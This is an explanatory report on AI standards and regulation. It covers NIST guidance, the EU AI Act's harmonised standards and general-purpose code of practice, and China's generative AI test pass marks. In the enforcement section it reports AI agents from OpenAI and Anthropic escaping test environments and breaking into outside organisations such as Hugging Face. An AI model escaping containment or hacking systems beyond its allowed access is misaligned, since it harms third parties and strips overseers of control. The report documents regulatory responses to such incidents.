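A better defence is that voluntary documents often become binding later. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework was voluntary when it appeared in 2014, but in 2017 Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. The Pentagon writes another NIST guide, on protecting sensitive information, into its contracts, so a supplier that ignores it can lose the work. Contracts could make NIST's AI guidance binding in the same way. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 wanted stronger contract terms on incident reporting and vendors' responsibilities,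 according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

State law can also give companies a reason to follow NIST's guidance. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. Colorado's 2024 law, as passed, offered a comparable defence to companies that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, though legislators postponed the law before it took effect.

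Regulators and courts may also use the documents. KPMG (2026) expects that regulators could treat NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity as a benchmark for diligence. A court hearing a negligence case would naturally look to published guidance for the standard of care, though this is the least predictable route.

The precedents make the reply convincing, but a document does not become stricter by becoming binding. If a contract only required the warehouse employer to follow NIST's framework, the employer could comply with a floor of 80%, 90% or any other figure it could defend as reasonable. A buyer or legislature that wanted 90% would have to specify that number in the contract or law.

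## The EU's harmonised standards for high-risk AI

The European Union has made AI risk management compulsory for some uses but has left private committees to write most of the detail. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose employees, assess borrowers or support the police. These requirements are broadly worded. For example, a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its remaining risks must be "acceptable".

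Since 1985, the EU has regulated products by stating essential requirements in law and having technical bodies write harmonised standards that explain how to meet them. If a company follows a harmonised standard, public authorities must presume that its product meets the matching requirement. No NIST document offers this legal benefit, called the presumption of conformity. General-purpose models have separate rules and a code of practice, which does not carry this presumption.

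### One hiring tool, from law to market

Suppose a software company wants to sell European employers a tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, like the one in the last section. Employment is one of eight areas that the Act lists as high-risk. The company cannot avoid the rules by leaving the final choice to a recruiter, because the Commission's draft guidelines, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises, classify a tool by its intended purpose and treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems.

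The Act's essential requirements therefore apply. The company must manage the tool's risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs, give employers proper information and allow for human oversight. The tool must be accurate, robust and secure. Article 17 also requires the company to run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for building, checking and monitoring its products.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, then requests matching standards. Its *General FAQ* lists ten areas: one for each of those eight requirements, one for quality management and one for conformity assessment, the check that a product complies.

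The request goes to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. CENELEC deals with electrical products and CEN with most others. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Experts from companies, universities and civil society groups join the committee through their national bodies. Commission officials attend as observers but do not write the text. When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public comment, a stage called the enquiry, and then normally vote on the final version.

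A published standard has no legal effect under the Act until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. To be cited, it must meet criteria the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC, such as whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. The European Parliament or a national government can still object afterwards, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

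Once a standard is cited, the hiring company is presumed to comply if it follows that standard, and an authority that doubts this must disprove it. Harmonised standards remain voluntary, so a rival can use its own method if it shows that the method satisfies the Act. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. It gives no protection under other laws, so a woman the tool unfairly rejects could still sue for discrimination.

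The hiring company then carries out the conformity assessment itself, checking its own procedures and technical documents. Among the uses on the Act's high-risk list, only biometric systems can currently need an outside assessor. The company then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database. National authorities can inspect the documents later, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

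Standards matter more for some AI built into other products. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it has followed harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also followed harmonised standards that cover all of the Act's requirements for the AI. Common specifications, which are substitute rules the Commission can write itself, would also count. Until one or the other covers all the requirements, the manufacturer has to pay an outside body for the check.

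### Three years of delay

The Commission sent its first request for the standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The AI Act was still a proposal. The Commission wanted the standards by the end of April 2025. That deadline was very optimistic, since the Commission estimates that a European standard takes six years on average.

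In February 2025 a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the officials had found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The April deadline passed without a finished standard. More than 160 people attended JTC 21's meeting in Norway the next month, where the Commission again stressed the urgency, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

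CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure in October 2025. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish the six most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would address their comments in the next version of the standard. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls the measure exceptional and temporary, and says the working groups and the public would still see each draft.

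Even that would have been too late, because the duties for hiring tools and most other high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission therefore proposed to delay them until standards and other support were available. The proposal would have left companies unsure of the date, and a slow committee could have postponed the law.

The final version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets fixed dates. It moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. According to the regulation, late standards and the slow creation of national authorities made compliance more burdensome than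 expected.

For job applicants, the effects of the delay can last beyond the date the duties begin, because providers can keep selling a system that is already on the market without meeting the duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. A company that launches its hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell the same version for years. The exemption will matter less for tools that need frequent retraining, although companies and authorities may disagree about which updates count as significant.

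### EN 18286, the first AI Act standard

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The national bodies did hold a formal vote on it.

CEN and CENELEC already had an international standard available, ISO/IEC 42001, described in the last section. The Commission ruled it out because its purpose and concept of risk differ from the Act's. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage whatever might affect its own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A hiring tool that rejects good female applicants might pose little risk to the vendor's business but a serious risk to the applicants.

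The British standards body, BSI (2026), compared ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 and found several gaps, which EN 18286 is meant to fill. The hiring company would need, among other things:

- a strategy for complying with the Act, including the conformity assessment;
- procedures for designing, checking and validating each AI system, where ISO/IEC 42001 has requirements only for the general process;
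- procedures for managing data, which are optional controls in ISO/IEC 42001;
- a system for monitoring each product after sale;
- procedures for reporting serious incidents and for dealing with the authorities.

EN 18286 is a process-based standard and, like ISO/IEC 42001, does not specify how fairly an AI tool must treat women. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", which is a strong claim for a document about company procedures. The Commission's checklist says that harmonised standards should set requirements for products, not for a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 could hardly do that, because Article 17 of the AI Act itself regulates the company.

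Citation gives the hiring company a presumption only for Article 17, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes. For everything else it still needs the other standards. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gave their position on 10 July 2026:

| Draft standard | Subject | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public consultation until 30 July |
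| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public consultation until 20 August |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |

The bias and data drafts matter most for hiring, and they were the furthest behind. EN 18286 took about a year to go from the start of its enquiry to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, a draft whose enquiry began in September 2026 would be cited in about September 2027, three months before the duties begin. Skipping the formal vote would save some time, but companies would still have to design their testing before they could read the final text.

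If the standards are late again, the Commission could issue guidance or write common specifications. It told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that industry dominates JTC 21. It describes independent experts and civil society as outnumbered and underfunded, and accuses large technology companies of steering the committee towards weak standards. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, cites the group's finding that 54 of the committee's 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%.

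In response, the Commission cites a survey that the committee's own inclusiveness group began in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If consultants are counted as independents, as the survey may have done, the companies' share in the campaigners' figures is 54 out of 143, or 38%. The Commission has no official statistics to settle the question, because the membership list does not show who employs each expert.

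The Commission also defends a large role for industry, on the grounds that writing technical specifications takes people who know how the systems work and that companies are the main users of the standards. Both points are true, but the same companies save money if a standard is lenient.

Public-interest groups take part in the standards work. The consumer group ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it contributed to EN 18286 from the start. The trade union confederation leads the inclusiveness group. A small-business body chairs the working group responsible for EN 18286, though this helps small companies more than it answers a complaint about companies in general.

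Money limits how much these groups can do. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37m a year and the trade unions €366,000, and those sums cover all standards, not only AI. The Commission accepts that long procedures and the cost of taking part make it hard for them to contribute. Committees that work by consensus favour whoever can afford to attend for years, so a count of members probably understates the advantage of large companies. The October 2025 shortcut may have increased that advantage, since the small drafting group drew on the people who were already most active.

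### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory took its case to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the committee's minutes and its working documents, and to require consultants to name their clients. The Commission already applies similar rules to the expert groups that advise it.

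The Commission gave two main answers. It said it did not hold the information, since JTC 21's documents sit on the standards organisations' platform and show only which national body appointed each expert. It also argued that a draft is not part of EU law until the Official Journal cites it, so the public has no overriding right to see drafts or minutes, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Anyone can comment on a draft during the enquiry.

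CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal who said what. Such rules help people compromise, because an engineer can concede a point without embarrassing an employer. That is a reason to keep individual remarks private, but a poor reason to hide who employs the engineer. The Commission's point about drafts is not a better reason, because the people who write a draft also write the law it becomes.

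The European Ombudsman replied that important issues remained, because the standards become part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, formally asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Ombudsman requests do not bind the Commission.

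### Engineers and fundamental rights

For most of their history, the EU's harmonised standards dealt with physical safety. Engineers can agree on how much weight a lift cable should hold without settling any moral question. The AI Act uses harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights, and critics say this leaves political choices to technical committees.

For example, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply through the hiring tool, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women have the experience the job requires. A perfectly accurate tool would shortlist exactly those people. But it would shortlist women at 60% of the rate for men, and so fail the 80% rule that the employer in the last section adopted. To pass while still shortlisting all 50 men, it would have to include ten women without the required experience.

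An engineer can calculate both measures but cannot say which one a fair employer should prefer. That depends on why fewer women have the experience, whether the job requires it, and what society expects of employers. If the bias standard specified one measure, it would decide the question for every company that relied on the presumption of conformity.

The Commission points out that it decides what to request, can refuse to cite a standard, and must check that the text gives the protection the Act requires. Equinet, a network of public equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights also take part in the drafting. These safeguards would probably catch a standard that ignored discrimination. They are less useful when the committee has to choose between two defensible meanings of fairness, because either one might pass the review. The bias standard could avoid the choice by requiring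 companies to report both measures and leaving the question of what is acceptable to discrimination law.

### Paying to read the law

Standards bodies normally sell their documents. DIN (2026) lists the German and English edition of the EN 18286 draft from €149.80. A software company would need several standards, but this price is a small expense for it. A rejected applicant who wanted to know what the company had to do would also have to pay.

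The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has made it hard to defend restricting public access to harmonised standards. In 2016, in *James Elliott Construction*, a case about building materials, it held that these standards form part of EU law. On 5 March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org*, it ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them, after the Commission had refused two non-profit groups' request for toy safety standards. The Commission now accepts that it must disclose standards once they have legal effect, as EN 18286 has had since October 2026.

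Standards bodies would rather let people read standards free of charge but keep the copyright, according to *CEN and CENELEC’s response to the Single Market Strategy* (2025). On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would partly address critics' objections. It would put about 3,650 harmonised standards online free of charge, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the regulation would also strengthen the duty to include small firms, academics and civil society, and cut the average drafting time from six years to four. Parliament and the national governments have yet to approve it.

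Free access would reduce the standards bodies' income, which someone would have to replace. If companies replaced it by paying higher fees, they might gain more influence over the committees. Public money would avoid that problem, and a subsidy is easier to justify because the Commission expects the reform as a whole to save companies about €300m a year in compliance costs.

### Whether a general standard can contain a pass mark

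The Act requires companies to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they define in advance and that suit the system's purpose, but it does not set the thresholds itself. The standards could, and there is a good argument that they should, because an authority that wants to overturn the presumption of conformity has to show that a product falls short of the law. That is difficult when no one has specified how well the product must perform. The Commission's checklist also requires tests that show compliance in an objectively verifiable way.

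But the same general standards have to cover tools that rank job applicants, grade students and help the police, so a single pass mark would not suit them, just as it would not have suited NIST's framework. Aviation regulators could set a single limit of one in a billion because losing an aircraft is much the same harm whatever system causes it. A wrong decision about a warehouse job is not comparable to a wrong decision about an arrest.

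A general standard can still specify how companies measure, even if it sets no pass mark. In the last section's example, the tool shortlisted 30% of men and 25.5% of women. If the company had tested it on 200 men and 200 women, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about three times in ten even if the tool treated both sexes alike. With 2,000 of each, it would appear by chance less than once in 500 tests. A standard could therefore require a minimum sample and a stated margin of error for every high-risk system. Employers could then compare two vendors' figures, and an authority would have reliable figures to check.

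Specific pass marks would have to come from narrower standards. JTC 21 is already working on one for computer vision, and the Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that combine the Act's requirements with those of existing product laws. These combined standards may eventually give toymakers and lift manufacturers a number to meet. Hiring software has no product law of its own, so its pass mark would have to come from a dedicated hiring standard, common specifications, or judges deciding discrimination cases after the tool has rejected people.

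## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Its duties for them began on 2 August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force. Harmonised standards take years to write and were unlikely to be ready by then, so the Act lets developers, which it calls providers, use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

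Every provider must document its models and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Article 55 of the Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate each model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Systemic risks are dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Article 55 contains little detail on how to meet these duties, so the code has a long chapter on safety and security.

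### Models above 10^25 operations

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. At the same time, it can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. For example, a provider whose training run went badly might show that its model scores far below the leading ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, all the duties apply.

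The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking into account factors such as its test results and number of users, and can change the threshold.

### Drafting and signatures

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had independent experts draft the code in four working groups. Nine of these experts led the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The nine included Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Markus Anderljung, first author of the 2023 paper that proposed much the same duties for frontier models.

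The text changed considerably between the first draft, in November 2024, and publication on 10 July 2025. The first draft put large-scale discrimination among the risks that every provider had to treat as systemic. The third draft made it optional, and the final text lists it only among the examples providers must draw on when looking for further risks. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained key performance indicators for checking whether a signatory had kept its commitments, but the final safety and security chapter has none.

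Companies and politicians lobbied throughout the drafting. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the planned requirements unworkable in February 2025, and the US government pressed the Commission not to adopt the code. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the third draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights voluntary. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions separate workshops with model developers as a source of feedback for the final round. It is hard to prove which changes the lobbying caused, but dropping the indicators and the compulsory discrimination assessment made the code easier for companies to follow.

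Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory can show that it complies with the Act by adhering to the code, which involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than proving compliance in its own way. The Act also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Adhering to the code brings a weaker benefit than following a harmonised standard, which creates a presumption of conformity, because the code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

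The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the leading Chinese developers, are also missing from the list.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and complained that the copyright provisions overreached. It must therefore prove that it meets the transparency and copyright duties in some other way. For this reluctant company, at least, safety rules were not the main obstacle. Refusing to sign does not exempt anyone from the Act.

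### What the safety chapter fixes and leaves open

A signatory first writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must then complete a full assessment of each model before release, and repeat it when the model or its risks change materially.

| Step | What the code fixes | What the provider chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Which other risks count as systemic |
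| Set risk tiers | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, with at least one that the model has not reached | Where each tier begins and which safeguards it triggers |
| Evaluate | Methods that are at least state of the art, usually with outside evaluators as well | The tests, and whether to express the risk as a number or as a word such as "moderate" |
| Add a safety margin | Allowance for faulty tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail | The size of the margin |
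| Decide | No development, release or use unless the risks are acceptable | What is acceptable |
| Mitigate | Safeguards that withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them | Which safeguards to use |
| Report | A report to the AI Office by the time of release, and deadlines for reporting incidents | What to remove from the public summary to protect security or trade secrets |
| Allocate responsibility | Four responsibilities that the provider must assign | Who holds each one |

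A provider might test whether its model would help novices make a biological weapon by giving 200 novices a set of related tasks and letting half of them use the model. If 20% of those with only the internet succeed, compared with 28% of those who also have the model, the model has multiplied the success rate by 1.4. If the provider's framework requires stronger safeguards at 1.5, with a safety margin of 0.2, any result above 1.3 counts as reaching that tier, so the provider must add the safeguards before release. A rival that set the same tier at 2, with the same margin, could release an identical model without them.

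The margin has to allow for uncertainty in the test, though, which weakens the rival's position. With 100 people in each group, a measured ratio of 1.4 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true ratio as high as 2.3. The rival would need about 200 people in each group to lower that upper limit to 2. The AI Office could reasonably object to a margin of 0.2 based on the smaller trial. But the code requires only an "appropriate" margin and sets no confidence level, so the rival could argue that 95% was too strict.

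The code is more specific about the theft of model weights. Each provider sets its own security goal, but the goal must cover insiders and attackers without state backing. The code defines these attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1m on one operation. An appendix lists protective measures, such as encrypting the weights and limiting who can access them, but a provider can substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. This is close to a performance-based standard, with a recommended design for companies that want one.

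Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A provider can go without them if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. If it finds nobody, it must treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty.

In its report to the AI Office, the provider must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which lets officials see more than the summary scores.

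If the model contributes to a serious incident, the provider has two days to report a severe disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

### Making a loose duty precise

The code's rules on responsibility show how officials can make a vague duty more specific without changing the law. Article 55 requires a provider to reduce systemic risks but does not specify who in the company should do it. The code requires the provider to divide responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, monitoring them and giving assurance that the controls are adequate.

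The code then describes an arrangement that counts as compliance. A board committee oversees the risks. The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also run research or products. An internal auditor or someone similar checks the whole system. A provider can organise itself differently but must show that its arrangement is suitable.

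The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses the wording and purpose of the code's commitment on allocating responsibility for risk, compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and sets out priorities and a detailed checklist. The report interprets the code and does not amend it, so a provider can disagree. But a company that skips an item on the checklist can no longer easily claim that it did not know what "clear" responsibilities meant.

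### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

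The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One required developers of some of the most advanced models to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other required more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data to supply them and explain how they comply with copyright law. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and concludes from the requests that it now expects providers to have their documents ready.

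In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

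Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The dispute is over whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers conclude that the escapes fall outside it. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official responds that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

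This is sensible policy, because the exemption protects experiments and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in one. Its legal basis is weaker, because the Act mostly regulates models that are on the market. The code commits signatories to managing risks throughout development, but the Commission can fine them only for breaking the Act. If the courts sided with the lawyers, the commitments about development would be close to voluntary.

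The office's capacity is also limited. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before enforcement began, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the EU aimed to have more evaluation capacity in operation by 2027. For now the office will have to rely heavily on tests that providers run or pay for.

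### Grading the companies' frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, it gives quotations from the framework, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

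Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where the companies could most easily copy older industries. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%, although the code recommends having one. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit.

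There are reasons to be cautious about these grades. All six researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stronger AI risk management, and one of them was the lead author of the benchmark behind the criteria. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that a company may do more, or less, than its document promises. They also graded published documents, whereas the AI Office receives unredacted ones. A score of 18% is therefore better evidence of how little outsiders can hold a company to than of how much of the necessary safety work it has done.

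### Who sets the pass mark

The main criticism of the code is that companies choose the standard by which they judge their own models. The study by Stelling and colleagues supports this criticism. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many of their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Several companies measured their risk against that of competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the whole industry. The study also found commitments that had weakened over time without a clear justification.

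Defenders of the code can reply that there is no agreed threshold for acceptable risk. Marta Ziosi, who was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the code, and her colleagues found no stable scientific consensus on managing frontier risks. Aviation regulators could derive a limit for new aircraft from the accident record of old ones, but no such record exists for AI-assisted biological attacks, so any limit on their probability written in 2025 would have been largely a guess.

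cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Virkkunen as saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This would be a poor rule for regulators because it would reward companies for keeping quiet about risks.

The defenders' reply is a convincing argument against a single numerical limit on catastrophic risk, but it does not justify letting providers set every other level themselves. The drafters defined the minimum attacker that security must withstand without agreeing on an acceptable risk of theft. They could also have set a minimum sample size for trials with novices, or a confidence level for the safety margin. Either would have exposed the rival in the earlier example without settling how much biological risk society should accept.

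The code gives the AI Office a way to raise the standard gradually. Providers must use methods that are at least state of the art, which the code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. If one company adopts a better test, the office can ask the others why they have not. It also sees every signatory's framework in full, so it would know if one company set its biological tier at 1.5 and another at 2. The difference between 18% and 54% suggests such comparisons could achieve a lot before anyone agrees on a pass mark. These comparisons will work only if the office is prepared to reject a company's justification. By early December 2026, its public enforcement had not gone beyond asking for information.

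## China's test standards for generative AI

The Chinese government publishes pass marks for generative AI, whereas the EU's code lets each developer choose its own. To meet China's security standard, a company has to show that at least 90% of a model's answers to a set of risky questions contain nothing from an official list of 31 risks. Companies assess public chatbots against the standard before launch.

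### Standards, labels and filing

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued jointly by seven agencies, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if their services could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as most public chatbots could. Companies that use a model only for research or internal work are exempt, however powerful the model is, because the rules depend on public access rather than computation.

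The Measures do not specify how to carry out the assessment. That was left to National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the cybersecurity committee of China's standards agency. The two main kinds of Chinese national standard are mandatory (GB) and recommended (GB/T). Recommended standards are voluntary on paper, but companies have little choice about following them once officials use them to judge applications.

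The labelling rules for AI-generated content rely on a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to add a visible label, such as a watermark reading "generated by AI", and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that more than 30 companies in Shanghai have begun checking that they can read each other's hidden labels. The standard is prescriptive and easy to enforce, because inspectors can check whether a label is present. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which compares several countries' rules, concludes that China's cover AI output more completely than any others.

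TC260 first published the security standard in February 2024 as a technical document, TC260-003. The government issued a revised version in April 2025 as a recommended standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November. More than half of its 41 drafting organisations are companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. The others include state laboratories, universities and a police research institute.

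Under TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a developer could test its own model or hire someone else to do it. If it ran the tests itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance had to sign the report, which the developer submitted to the authorities with its filing. A developer that missed a requirement could still submit the report, but had to explain the failure and how it would fix it.

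Companies file their own models with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A company whose app only calls a model that someone else has filed registers with the regulator's local office instead. By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Every app must display the name of its model and its filing or registration number.

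### Filing as a licence

Filing works much like licensing, though the term suggests only notifying the government. In 2025 the regulator ran a national campaign against abuses that included unfiled models. Officials in Shanghai had 15 large platforms remove unfiled AI products, along with tools for cloning faces and voices without permission. By June, the platforms had taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline. The government can also block a foreign service that breaks the rules.

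The main objection to this arrangement is that it gives officials wide discretion. Unlike American drug law, the Interim Measures list no grounds for refusal. They also set no deadline for a decision, so a company has little basis for challenging a delay.

Filing is at least not reserved for a few favoured companies. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide for foreign companies, puts the total at the end of June at 988 completed filings, 257 more than four months earlier. But the published totals omit applications that officials refused or companies abandoned. Sabio also warns that foreign companies that leave filing until the product is finished may find that their overseas model cannot go through the process.

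### The 31 risks and the pass marks

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the current version of the standard, sorts the 31 risks into five groups:

- eight violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography, and spreading false and harmful information;
- nine kinds of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, sex, age or health;
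- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation;
- two risks for sensitive services such as medical advice: grossly inaccurate answers and useless ones.

The first group closely follows the content that the Interim Measures prohibit.

Checks begin with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, the developer samples it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the developer must not use that source. It samples again after collection, then filters everything that remains. The standard then describes five tests:

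| What the developer tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, checked once by people and once by software | 90% free of the listed risks each time |
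| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The figures have not changed since 2024, when TC260-003 stated all of them as requirements. In the 2025 version, the 90% mark is still in the main text, but the other figures in the table are in an appendix of reference methods. The 90% applies to the model's answers before any filter removes the bad ones, so users should see fewer bad answers than appear in the test.

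### One chatbot takes the test

Suppose a company wants to launch a chatbot for students. It writes 2,000 risky questions covering all 31 risks and tests the chatbot on 1,000 of them, chosen at random. Its reviewers pass 930 of the answers and its software passes 941, so both scores are above 90%.

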